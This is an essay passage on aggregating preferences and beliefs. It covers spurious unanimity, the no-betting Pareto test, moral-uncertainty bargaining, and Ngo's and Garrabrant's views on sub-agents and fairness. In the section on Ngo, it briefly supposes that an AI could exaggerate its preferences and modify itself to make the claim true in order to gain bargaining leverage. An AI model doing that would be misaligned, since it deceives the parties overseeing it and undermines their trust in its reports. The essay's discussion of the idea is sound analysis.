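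Mongin shows that in Savage's theory, where one can divide events as finely as one likes, any difference in beliefs is enough to produce such cases if people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Suppose Alice gives red a probability of 60 per cent and Bob gives it 55 per cent. Add a spinner that both think has an 87 per cent chance of landing on shaded. Alice thinks the chance of getting both red and shaded is about 52 per cent, while Bob thinks it is about 48 per cent. Each would rather win the cake in the case they think more likely, so they again agree for opposite reasons.

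### Why a single ranking needs a dictator

Mongin's argument doesn't require the observer to maximise expected utility, but if the observer does, ex ante Pareto runs into a separate problem. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved an impossibility result in 1979 for groups that combine their members' beliefs separately from their values. In 1995 Mongin used Savage's axioms to prove another, for people who differ in both beliefs and values and an observer who has one set of probabilities and one utility function. Under the weaker form of ex ante Pareto, which covers only cases where everyone strictly prefers the same option, the observer has to adopt one person's probabilities or utilities, which makes that person a dictator. Under the stronger form, no such observer is possible.

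The cause is the mismatch in the job example. To satisfy ex ante Pareto, the observer must rank policies by a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$. The ratio of Alice's coefficient to Bob's is then $9w_A/w_B$ for red and $w_A/(9w_B)$ for green. An observer with one set of probabilities and a utility function that ignores the colour needs the same ratio for both, which is impossible if both weights are positive. If $w_B$ is zero, Bob's terms disappear and so does the conflict. The observer then has Alice's utility function and her belief that red is 90 per cent likely, so Alice dictates both values and beliefs.

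Critch's robot avoids this result because the value it places on a division of the cake depends on the cake's colour. It gives Alice's utility more weight when the cake is red. Economists call utilities that vary in this way *state-dependent*. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, reports that Mongin found in 1998 that an observer with state-dependent utilities can rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities even if their beliefs differ.

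According to Mongin and Pivato, Mongin eventually argued against this solution because the observer's probabilities are no longer unique and so can't represent beliefs. The robot's behaviour fits the earlier description, in which red and green are equally likely. It also fits, just as well, a description in which red is 90 per cent likely, Alice's weight is always one, and Bob's weight is one-ninth after red and nine after green. We couldn't work out which description is correct from any choice the robot makes.

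Giving up expected utility theory doesn't help much. Zuber considers a far wider class of preferences, which satisfy statewise dominance but need not satisfy independence when probabilities are unknown. If people's values are sufficiently diverse, an observer with such preferences can satisfy ex ante Pareto only if everyone maximises expected utility and has the same beliefs. Many economists have therefore kept the requirements on the observer and restricted the Pareto principle.

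### Counting only agreed probabilities

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, introduce their restriction with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each gives utility 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each therefore wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83 per cent. Both want to fight because each puts his own chance at 85 per cent or more. If they had similar beliefs, at least one would back down. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that society should stop it.

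Their principle applies only to what they call *lotteries*, which are prospects where everyone agrees on the probability of each possible outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be indifferent too. The duel and the cake bet are not lotteries, so the principle gives society no reason to approve of either.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that society satisfies this principle exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of people's utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities. The weights on probabilities must add up to 1 but needn't match the weights on utilities. Ruling out negative weights requires further conditions.

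The result for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem applied to lotteries. The result for beliefs is less obvious, since the principle applies only when people agree on probabilities. Suppose that everyone gives event $E$ a probability of one half. Everyone is then indifferent between getting $x$ if $E$ occurs and $y$ otherwise, and the reverse. Society must be indifferent too, so if it prefers $x$ to $y$, it must also give $E$ a probability of one half. Because events can be divided finely, Gilboa and colleagues can extend this reasoning to events on which people disagree. They show that society's probability for an event is a linear function of the probabilities people give it.

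With equal weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities, society prefers sharing the cake to the bet no matter how it weights their beliefs. Howard Raiffa had described this pattern in 1968, noting that a panel of experts might all prefer one option even though another was better by their average utilities and average probabilities. Raiffa thought it correct to choose the option that was better by the averages.

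### Telling bets from other agreements

The restriction to agreed probabilities excludes many harmless agreements, because people's beliefs may differ in ways that don't matter to the choice. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) gives the example of Agnes, a computer scientist who needs $1 million to start a company. The company will make a net profit of $10 million if it succeeds and lose the $1 million if it fails. Agnes thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of success, but she won't risk her own money. Barry, a risk-neutral investor, thinks the chance is only 30 per cent. Agnes asks him to provide the money in return for half the profit, and he is willing.

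Barry expects to gain from this deal if the chance of success is more than one in six. Agnes risks none of her own money, so she gains whatever the chance is. Their beliefs differ, but they would make the same deal if they both held Agnes's beliefs or both held Barry's.

This suggests a different test, the *no-betting* version of the Pareto principle, on which people's agreement counts only if some single belief would lead all of them to prefer the option if they shared it. The start-up passes this test, but the cake bet fails because Alice prefers it to sharing only if she puts the probability of red above 2/3, and Bob only if he puts it below 1/3.

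Mongin's argument has a broader basis than the no-betting test, because he thinks unanimity can be spurious even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" want the old way of life to end but regret that the poor will be more comfortable, and the "sentimentalists" have the opposite preferences. Each group supports the bridge because the effect it wants matters more to it than the effect it regrets. Mongin thinks an observer need not endorse this agreement either. But people often accept something they dislike to get something they want more, and if that made their agreement worthless, an observer could ignore most compromises.

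Gilboa and colleagues avoid this conclusion by distinguishing tastes from beliefs. If one person prefers apples and another prefers bananas, they can both benefit from trading fruit, and neither is mistaken. Suppose instead that one person thinks oil has a 2/3 chance of costing more than $100 a barrel in a year, another thinks the chance is 1/3, and each bets a dollar on it. The mathematics of the two exchanges is the same, but the two bettors can't both be right. An agreement becomes suspect when people would not make it without their conflicting beliefs. A mistaken belief alone isn't enough to discredit an agreement, as the start-up shows, since Agnes and Barry can't both be right either.

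The no-betting test is lenient in one respect, because the shared belief can be one that nobody holds. Suppose Alice and Bob both think there is a 1 per cent chance that the cake will be blue, and they add a clause to their bet that gives each of them a whole cake if it is. The bet now passes the test, because both would prefer it to sharing if they were certain that the cake was blue. But they still accept it mainly because they disagree about red and green.

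Gilboa and colleagues do not limit the test to beliefs that people hold, because if each person may be wrong, all of them may be. This also lets an outsider apply the test without knowing anyone's beliefs, which are hard to observe. Gilboa and colleagues wanted to change the ordinary Pareto principle as little as possible, so their test rejects an agreement only if no belief could justify it.

Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed a stricter approach in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (2014), using only weighted averages of the beliefs people actually hold. An arrangement is *belief-neutral inefficient* if it is inefficient under every such average, and *belief-neutral efficient* if it is efficient under every one. Arrangements that are efficient under some averages but not others are neither.

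The cake bet is belief-neutral inefficient. If red is 90 per cent likely, as Alice believes, the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. The robot could instead ignore the colour, give Alice the whole cake with probability 0.7, and otherwise cut it in half. That would still be worth 27 to Alice, but 6 to Bob. For any other average of their beliefs, either sharing or a similar lottery does better than the bet. This result doesn't depend on who is right about the colour, or on how one compares Alice's utility with Bob's.

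Another test, proposed by Billot and Qu in 2021, has each person judge the options by everyone else's beliefs as well as their own. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe it as an imaginary exchange of beliefs. Society has to respect the agreement only if everyone would keep the same preference after the exchange. The table compares this test with the no-betting test and includes a version of the cake bet in which half a cake is worth only 13 to each person.

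| Agreement | The parties' probabilities | Shared probabilities at which both gain | Passes no-betting test? | Survives exchange of beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duel (first man wins) | 85% and 15% | None | No | No |
| Cake bet, half worth 20 (red) | 90% and 10% | None | No | No |
| Cake bet, half worth 13 (red) | 90% and 10% | About 43% to 57% | Yes | No |
| Start-up (success) | 90% and 30% | Above about 17% | Yes | Yes |

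When half a cake is worth only 13, Alice and Bob would do better to toss a coin for the whole cake, which gives each an expected utility of 15. They could let the colour decide instead of a coin, and they have a good reason to do so, even though each also has a mistaken or at least disputed reason for expecting to win. This bet fails the exchange test because Alice would expect only 3 from it if she adopted Bob's belief. The test seems too strict, since an observer who thought both colours equally likely would choose the bet for both their sakes.

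### When agreed probabilities mislead

In all these cases the danger comes from disagreement, but Mongin also describes a case in which people agree on a probability and an observer should still reject it. Suppose 10 per cent of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing the other's ball. An observer who has seen neither ball asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two.

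Someone who drew a black ball will give a 90 per cent probability that the number of white balls drawn is even, because the other person probably drew black too. Someone who drew a white ball will give 10 per cent for the same reason. If both answer 10 per cent, the observer can infer that both drew white and that the number is therefore certainly even, although both people think it is very probably odd. Any average of their answers would still be 10 per cent.

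The example counts against the principle of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler. The two people agree on the probability that the number is even, so a prize that depends on this is a lottery in the principle's sense. If both want the prize to go to the same charity, both would rather have it paid out on an odd number, and the observer knows that the prize would not be paid in that case. Mongin had considered respecting unanimous preferences only when people agree about both values and probabilities. He rejected this because it would require an expected-utility maximiser to follow unanimous judgements of probability, as in the urn case.

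An observer can often do better by using what people's beliefs reveal. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) argues that an observer who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the restricted principle can already identify their private information from the states they have ruled out, and so knows enough to pool it. The ex post approach allows this because it leaves the observer free to form a belief from all the available evidence. Mongin considers the approach rather uninformative because it doesn't specify how the observer should form that belief.

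The problem disappears if the two people tell each other their answers. Each then infers that the other drew white, and they agree with the observer that the number is even. In more complicated cases they may need to exchange revised estimates several times, and Mongin conjectures that no fixed number of rounds would always be enough. Critch assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from them. The urn example therefore gives no reason to reject their bet, and the case against the bet has to be based on the disagreement that remains.

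### Sets of beliefs

Alice and Bob might be easier to reconcile if they were less sure of their probabilities. Economists often represent an unsure person by a set of probability distributions. The person judges one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set, and otherwise reserves judgement. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that an observer who judges options in this way can satisfy ex ante Pareto and give everyone positive weight if all the individuals' sets overlap. The observer's own set must lie within the overlap.

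Suppose Alice thinks the probability of red is between 40 and 95 per cent, and Bob thinks it is between 5 and 60 per cent. An observer could use the range where they overlap, from 40 to 60 per cent. Alice no longer prefers the bet to sharing, because she would prefer it only if every probability in her range were above 2/3. When people's sets of probabilities overlap, they can agree that one option is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good for each of them under the probabilities they share. They therefore can't reach agreements that depend on conflicting beliefs.

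Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that this solution is fragile. In his model, each person assigns every distribution a penalty, which is zero for the most plausible and higher for the others, rather than just sorting distributions into plausible and implausible. A person judges one option at least as good as another unless the second does better under some distribution by more than that distribution's penalty. Nakamura proves that the observer must give someone zero weight unless there is a distribution that everyone considers most plausible. If Alice thinks 51 per cent is most plausible and Bob thinks 49 per cent is, the observer must ignore one of them, even if both find all nearby figures almost as plausible. These preferences can violate transitivity and independence, and Nakamura accepts that using them for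 social evaluation is controversial.

Kurata and Nakamura find that spurious unanimity can occur even if everyone has the same set of beliefs. They study a principle about reserved judgement, under which society shouldn't consider one option at least as good as another if nobody does. In an example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, are comparing a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one state the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in the other the values are swapped. Both think the probability of the first state is between 20 and 80 per cent.

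Ann gains from the reform if that probability is above 70 per cent, and Bob gains if it is below 30 per cent. For each of them, some belief in the shared range favours the reform, so neither considers the status quo at least as good. The principle then prevents society from considering the status quo at least as good, although the reform lowers total utility by 40 in both states. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a society following this principle can give weight to several people's values only if those people all have the same single probability distribution, and that otherwise one person's values must prevail.

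They avoid this result by applying the principle only to options whose outcomes everyone ranks the same way. Suppose the reform is worth 30 to both politicians in the first state and −70 in the second. Ann now thinks the probability of the first state is between 60 and 80 per cent, and Bob thinks it is between 20 and 30 per cent. Neither is confident that the reform is at least as good as the status quo, but society would still adopt it if it used only the figure of 80 per cent. The restricted principle prevents society from discarding the other beliefs in this way. Whichever distribution we take from each person's set, society's set must include some weighted average of the distributions taken.

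A companion paper, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026), supports the view that conflicting beliefs cause the difficulty. It applies the same principle to people who accept the same probabilities but are unsure of their own values, and finds that no dictator is needed. For any selection of one utility function from each person's set, society's set must contain a utility function that is essentially a weighted sum of those selected.

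### Respect for each party's own judgement

A defender of ex ante Pareto can admit that the cake bet depends on a disagreement and still object to an observer overruling Alice and Bob. Each has considered the evidence, knows what the other thinks, and expects more from the bet than from sharing. Nobody can tell them the true probability of red, and an observer who relied on a third estimate would replace their judgement with one that might be no better.

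Mongin and Pivato describe the usual reply, that ex ante Pareto gives people authority over facts as well as values. An observer has to accept people's values, but can dispute their probabilities by pointing to evidence. This reply is strong if the observer has evidence that the parties lack, but weaker if they all interpret the same evidence differently. But an observer doesn't need a view about the colour to object to the cake bet, because the bet is inefficient under every average of Alice's and Bob's beliefs.

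Another defence is that an observer may be unable to avoid relying on people's beliefs. Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse argue that an outcome in one description of a choice is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. Suppose an observer describes the outcomes as "Alice and Bob have a bet" and "Alice and Bob share the cake". The bet is then worth 27 to each of them, and its total of 54 beats the 40 from sharing. Once the observer describes who gets the cake, the bet is worth only 30 in total. A still more detailed description could reverse the ranking again if, for example, Alice and Bob value half a cake at 20 only because they disagree about the filling. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse construct a case in which the ex post observer keeps switching between two options as the descriptions become finer, while the ex ante ranking stays the same.

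Mongin calls this line of criticism powerful. It shows that the ex post approach needs a rule for when to stop adding detail. A natural rule is to stop when no remaining disagreement about the facts affects the choice. In the cake case, the observer could stop at the division of the cake, since Alice and Bob disagree about nothing else. The rule may be hard to follow in a long, complicated plan, where people can disagree about the consequences of almost every outcome.

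The strongest reason to let Alice and Bob bet may be that the decision is theirs to make, whether or not the bet is better. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from the democratic idea that a decision is legitimate because the people affected made it. He thinks spurious unanimity is probably a problem for that idea too, but not a reason to abandon it. Alice and Bob own the robot, so they can tell it to carry out their bet even if an impartial observer would have preferred them to share. The same applies to Critch and Russell's rival countries. If a ban on bets led one country to prefer building its own system to joining a shared one, both could lose the benefits of cooperation.

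## Do the parts of a single agent have claims to fairness?

Alice and Bob can tell their robot to carry out a bet because each of them has something to lose and can agree to the risk. When one person takes a new job that pays more but takes up the evenings, their interest in income does better and their interest in free time does worse, but the same person gets the money and gives up the evenings. Diamond's case for fair chances and Fleurbaey's for fair outcomes are both about people, so they apply to an agent with several component values only if those components are like people in whatever respect makes unfairness objectionable.

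### The separateness of persons

In the 1960s, David Gauthier and John Rawls objected that utilitarianism ignores the *separateness of persons*. A larger benefit later can make up for what someone suffers now, but if one person suffers so that another can gain more, nothing makes up for the first person's loss. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, show that this difference remains when there is only a chance of the benefit.

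Albert, aged ten, has poor sight and a utility of 0.8. If a stranger leaves him alone, his sight is equally likely to become full (utility 1) or to get somewhat worse (say, 0.7). His expected utility is 0.85, so she can justify leaving him alone as the best she could do for him. If his sight gets worse, no later benefit will compensate him, but he was also the one who had the chance of gain. The next case adds Bob, who also starts at 0.8.

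| Case | Child | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert has the chance and the risk | Albert | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| | Bob | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bob has the chance, Albert the risk | Albert | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| | Bob | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In both cases, the children end up with 1 and 0.8 in state 1, and with 0.8 and 0.7 in state 2. A rule that depends only on how utility is spread in each state must therefore treat the cases alike. But when Bob has the chance and Albert the risk, the stranger can tell Albert only that she exposed him to a loss for Bob's sake. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey argue that, for some sizes of loss, she may leave things alone when both the chance and the risk are Albert's, but should step in when they fall to different children.

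They describe two views that explain this. On the first, both unequal outcomes and unequal chances are unfair. On the second, the *Competing Claims View*, inequality affects how strong people's claims are but isn't bad in itself. A person's claim to an option is stronger the more they would gain from it and the worse off they are compared with others. Only someone whose interests are at stake can have a claim.

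If free time takes Albert's place and income takes Bob's, there is only a risk of losing free time and only a chance of gaining income. But the agent has to justify the choice to just one person, and can give that person the same justification the stranger gave Albert when he was the only one affected. Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, hold that distributive justice must respect both the unity of the individual and the separateness of persons. Treating one person's interests as if they had competing claims would neglect the unity of the individual.

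Values directed at other people need more care, because those people can have claims to fairness. A parent who divides time between two children has a concern for each of them, but owes fairness to the children, not to the concerns. If the parent came to care less about one child, that child's claim would be as strong as before.

### Moral theories as bargainers

Some philosophers nevertheless treat the considerations within one person as if they were negotiating. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, examine a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct. They apply a weighted form of the Nash bargaining solution, giving each theory $i$ a weight equal to the person's credence in it, $p_i$, and choose the option that maximises

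$$\prod_i \big(E[u_i]-d_i\big)^{p_i}.$$

Here $d_i$ is theory $i$'s utility if there is no agreement. A clear attraction of the method is that rescaling a theory's utilities doesn't change the choice, so the person needn't put the theories on a common scale. The method also tends to avoid leaving any theory with very little.

It is hard to choose $d_i$ when the parties are moral theories. Two countries that fail to agree on a joint AI system may build separate ones, and each can estimate how that would go, but nothing comparable happens when two moral theories fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the bargaining "only metaphorical" and consider several artificial choices of $d_i$, such as the worst result for each theory, or the result of picking a theory at random and following it.

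Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also test the method on a donor, James, who is unsure whether to spend a fixed budget on poverty or on animal welfare. He has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours spending on poverty and 40 per cent in one that favours spending on animals, and each theory's utility rises in proportion to the money spent on its cause. With $d_i$ set at the worst result for each theory, the method recommends a 60/40 split. Many people find a split like this appealing. But the formula uses only expected utilities, so it gives the same score to a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of spending the whole budget on poverty and a 40 per cent chance of spending it all on animals. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the lottery. If this doubt is correct, the formula doesn't capture what attracts people to splitting.

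Another of their cases shows that fairness between theories depends on which decisions the person groups together. Jenny has equal credence in two theories. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. According to one theory, the choice about the money matters most, and according to the other, the choice about killing does.

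| Jenny's choices | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over each choice separately, Jenny should toss a fair coin both times, and each theory gets an average of 0. If they bargain over both choices at once, each theory's preferred option can be chosen on the issue where it has more at stake, and each gets 9. A sum with equal weights picks this compromise whether the choices are taken separately or together. Unlike bargaining, the sum requires the two theories' numbers to be comparable.

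Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the bargaining approach worse than one version of the weighted sum. The later published version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* leaves open which of the two is better.

Others divide resources instead of expected utilities. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, imagines an agent for each theory who receives a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that theory and can bargain with the other agents. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* defends a 60/40 split of donations between global health and future generations in a case much like James's. These proposals may give good advice, but they set the shares by the donor's confidence in each theory, and it isn't clear why a 40 per cent chance of being right would entitle a theory to 40 per cent of the money.

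### Ngo's two cake-lovers

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks of components as more than considerations. In 2025 he proposed a theory of *coalitional agency*, in which an agent is made up of sub-agents that both compete and cooperate, and each sub-agent is made up of smaller ones. He expects that any goal that can learn from experience will develop ways to avoid or win conflicts with other goals, and he thinks this happens in human minds. He hopes one theory can cover a person's sub-agents, a company and a country.

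A commenter doubted that it could. The parts of one animal survive and reproduce together or not at all, so evolution strongly favours cooperation between them, while separate animals in a group can succeed at each other's expense.

In Ngo's argument against the weighted sum, Alice and Bob merge into one agent. Each one's utility is linear in cake, so the tenth cake is worth as much as the first. If the merged agent maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it will give every cake to whoever has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, it won't care who gets the cakes, and the slightest incentive could lead it to give them all to one party. Ngo's original version added that Alice and Bob might want the new agent to value fairness between them, which a weighted sum doesn't allow for. They could toss a coin for control, but one of them would then have priority indefinitely.

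One reply is that the indifference depends on a cake for Alice taking the same resources to make as a cake for Bob. Suppose the available resources can make 10 cakes for Alice or 6 for Bob in one state, and 6 for Alice or 10 for Bob in a second, equally likely state.

| Policy | State 1 (Alice, Bob) | State 2 (Alice, Bob) | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 5 |
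| Half the resources each | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 4 |
| Same number of cakes each | 3.75, 3.75 | 3.75, 3.75 | 3.75 |

The agent is no longer indifferent, because the same resources produce more cakes for whoever is easier to supply. It will give the resources to that person as long as neither party's weight is more than 10/6 of the other's. Alice and Bob should both welcome this policy in advance. A commenter noted that someone who really values cakes linearly will give up a guaranteed number of them for a 50% chance of slightly more than twice as many. Anyone who finds the 10–0 result shocking is probably imagining people for whom the first few cakes matter more than the rest.

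Suppose the utility of $x$ cakes is $\sqrt{x}$ and there are 10 cakes to divide. An even split gives a total of $\sqrt5+\sqrt5$, or about 4.47, while giving all the cakes to one party yields $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. Maximizing a sum with equal weights therefore divides the cakes evenly, without any term for fairness. If Alice's weight is twice Bob's, she gets 8 cakes and he gets 2, so he still gets something even when the weights differ greatly.

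Ngo's problem still arises in a narrower form. Suppose cakes for Alice always take fewer resources, and the agent can make 10 for her or 6 for Bob in either state. Equal weights then always leave Bob with nothing. Weights of 3 for Alice and 5 for Bob make the agent indifferent again, since $3\times10=5\times6$. Linear utilities and a constant exchange rate make the boundary flat, which produces the same kind of tie as in the career example.

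Ngo agreed with the reply about costs and revised his argument to focus less on fairness and more on what can go wrong. Indifference is easily broken, the loser of a coin toss has a reason to back out, and the merged agent has no mechanism for respecting Alice's and Bob's interests separately. This makes merging risky for parties who can't foresee every situation.

Another commenter answered with the convexity argument that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. Ngo replied that parties can't always build the agent they would ideally choose. A marriage might do best, by both spouses' values, if one of them made every decision and gave proper weight to the other's wishes. But the other would rarely trust them to do this, so both keep some control, even though their decisions sometimes clash. A third commenter suggested that two AIs could jointly supervise the construction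 of a successor and check its code. Ngo thought this would work only if their goals were written out explicitly, and that even then the AIs might exaggerate. An AI could claim that going without cake makes it very angry, then modify itself to make the claim true and so improve its bargaining position.

He therefore prefers procedures that give each party a reason to behave honestly. In "I cut, you choose", one party divides the cake and the other picks a piece, so neither needs to know or trust the other's utility function. In the example with changing costs, dividing the resources this way gives each party half and an expected 4 cakes instead of 5. Parties who can lie or back out may reasonably accept that loss in exchange for security, but both would do better with an agent that maximized the sum if they could trust it to do so.

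The argument has less force inside one person, because an interest in income can't hold its own resources or leave. Still, someone who neglects rest for long enough may begin to sabotage their own work. An agent that expects this should include the sabotage among the consequences of its plans. It then has a practical reason to accommodate the need for rest, which is different from thinking that the need has been wronged.

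### A couple choosing where to live

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, accepts that the axioms imply a weighted sum but rejects one of them, independence. He replaces the sum with a weighted geometric average of the components' expected utilities. With equal weights, this ranks options by the product of the expected utilities, so it is an ex ante rule that favours balance. Like the square-root rule, it can therefore favour a coin toss between two lopsided options over either of them, as *unpacking geometric rationality* explains. Taking logarithms doesn't restore expected utility theory, because the result is a sum of logarithms of expectations, not the expectation of a single utility.

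Garrabrant's main example is a married couple. Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob to Boston, and since Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston. Then they learn that Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California. He much prefers California to either city, and for Alice it is about as good as Boston. They decide to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't. The following utilities fit the story, with California worth 2 to Alice and 10 to Bob.

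| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 17.6 |

Adding the same 80 per cent chance of California to both options has reversed the couple's preference, which violates independence. A fixed weighted sum can't produce this reversal. It favours Boston, with or without the possible job, unless Alice's weight is more than three times Bob's.

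Garrabrant's defence is that Bob's good prospects in California still count after the job falls through. *On The Independence Axiom* quotes his wider complaint that arguments for utility assume an agent stops caring about possibilities once an observation rules them out. If the couple keep caring about those possibilities, they will stick to Atlanta and won't pay to switch to Boston. Garrabrant thinks it also makes sense for one person to treat different kinds of preference this way.

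A commenter replied that the couple can keep the independence axiom if their utility function depends on the facts. For instance, they could rank cities by Bob's utilities if he gets the job and by Alice's if he doesn't. Their plan to go to California or else Atlanta then maximises ordinary expected utility. The commenter considered this more natural than preferences that change with the couple's probabilities.

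The outcome has to include that Bob had a good chance of a job and missed it. That he has no job offer isn't enough, because this is equally true when nobody has mentioned California, and then the couple choose Boston. The outcome must also include how good the chance was, because with the utilities in the table, the couple switch to Atlanta only if the probability of the job is above 5/9. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that additions like these would make independence impossible to violate, much as they threatened to make the principle of full information trivial.

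That objection is right about unlimited additions, but an agent can have good reasons for some additions. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey count what people would have received in other states as part of the outcome when it affects how fairly someone has treated them. This is plausible for a married couple. Alice agreed to a plan that would probably take her to California for Bob's sake, so she can reasonably ask for something in return. A commenter thought that Bob should compensate her, which could leave both of them better off than choosing Atlanta. Garrabrant answered that he had made the decision large so that efficient compensation would not obviously be possible.

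The case is also less clearly fair than it looks. If the job falls through, Bob loses California and must live in the city he likes least, with a utility of 1 to Alice's 3. Someone who cares about how people's lives turn out would be inclined to give him Boston.

The case for fair chances is even weaker within one person. Suppose Alice's preference is one woman's wish to live near her parents and Bob's is the same woman's ambition. After the job falls through, she lives in only one city, and the 80 per cent chance her ambition once had does nothing to satisfy it. Her disappointment may make her want to see her parents more, which would be an ordinary change in what she would enjoy. Without such a change, it's hard to see why missing out on the job should lead her to choose a city she would otherwise have turned down.

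In an example from Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, one treatment certainly gives Albert 1 and Bob 0.65. Another gives one of them 0.95 and the other 0.6, and a coin toss decides which. Some people would see a reason to choose the coin toss, even though it lowers both the better result and the worse one, because it gives each boy a chance at the better result. If the two numbers instead measured how well one person did at work and at home, and the person valued both equally, the coin toss would only make that person's life worse.

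### Balance as a value of the whole

A person may still want a life in which no important value does badly. This doesn't require any of the values to have a claim. Work and family may each be worth more to someone who has both, or the person may simply think a rounded life is better. One way to represent this is to add a bonus equal to the lower of the two utilities:

$$W = u_A + u_B + \min(u_A,u_B).$$

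Suppose one option gives work and family 5 each for certain, while another gives 12 to one and 0 to the other, depending on a fair coin toss. The toss has an expected value of 6 for each component, so under a plain sum it scores 12 and the certain option scores 10. With the bonus, the certain option scores 15 and the toss still scores 12.

As with the rule that subtracts half the gap between the utilities, the agent still maximises expected utility, but its utility function is no longer a weighted sum of $u_A$ and $u_B$, and here it violates ex ante Pareto. Ngo was therefore right that a weighted average cannot include fairness as an extra value, but an agent that gives up ex ante Pareto can include it without giving up independence.

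Alternatively, one can count balance as a third component, with a utility of $\min(u_A,u_B)$. Its expected utility is 5 for the certain option and 0 for the toss, so the components no longer rank the options the same way and the violation disappears. The overall utility is again a plain sum, now of three terms. This treats balance as one more thing the agent wants, which seems accurate for someone who would describe it that way. It also weakens Harsanyi's conclusion, since almost any utility function can be written as a weighted sum if one can add components freely.

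A concern for balance can look like fairness but be unrelated to it. One of Garrabrant's readers imagines two sub-agents who must each find a piece of a puzzle that is worthless unless complete. If their chances of success are independent, the chance of finishing the puzzle is the product of their separate chances, so the whole agent seems to follow Garrabrant's rule. But suppose one search plan finds both pieces or neither, with equal chances, and another always finds exactly one, with each piece equally likely. Each sub-agent has a half chance of success under both plans, so the product of expected utilities is ¼ for both. Yet the first plan finishes the puzzle half the time and the second never does. To prefer the first plan, the agent needs an ex post value for having both pieces.

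An agent that values balance must also avoid double counting. If exhaustion makes a high income less enjoyable, $u_A$ may already include some of the harm of neglecting everything else, and adding a bonus for balance would overstate that harm.

### What would settle the dispute

Part of the dispute is about what an agent prefers, which its choices can reveal. Of the earlier prospects, P satisfies A for certain, Q satisfies either A or B on the toss of a coin, and R satisfies both or neither on the toss of a coin. Suppose the agent treats A and B alike, and the outcome descriptions include diminishing returns and any later disappointment or resentment. If the agent still strictly prefers Q to P, it values fair chances. If it prefers R to Q, it values balance. If it is indifferent between all three, an equal-weight sum is enough to represent these preferences. James can test his wish to split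 the budget in a similar way, by asking whether he would accept a coin toss with the same expected spending on each cause.

These tests don't show whether a component deserves fairness, which depends on whether anyone would be worse off if the component lost. A woman who stops caring about money wrongs nobody, but a business partner whom the others force out has lost something and can complain. If a mind contained sub-agents with experiences and interests of their own, they would be more like the partner. The ability to bargain, deceive or obstruct wouldn't prove that a component had such interests, since it might learn to do all of these without anything being good or bad for it.

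## Should accurate predictions earn a value more influence?

A component's weight can shift under Critch's theorem without any appeal to fairness, but only if its beliefs differ from those of the other components. Two people can obviously disagree about the colour of a cake, but it is less obvious that one person's interests in income and free time can come with different estimates of whether a firm will thrive, because a person usually makes one estimate and uses it for both.

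### One model of the world

If the agent has a single *world-model*, meaning one set of probabilities for how the world works and how it responds to each action, the weights never change, because no component predicts better than another. Alice and Bob would also no longer both prefer the cake bet to sharing, because no shared probability of red makes the bet better for both. The only spurious unanimity left would be the kind Mongin finds among people with different values.

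The components must share the whole model, including the parts that don't matter to the present choice. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) imagines people who all believe that Brexit will harm the British economy. Some think government advisers correctly predicted the harm, while others think the advisers wrongly denied it. If everyone then learns that the advisers denied it, only the first group will change its mind. An agent with two such components would have to shift their weights once it learned what the advisers had said, even though the components had agreed about the economy.

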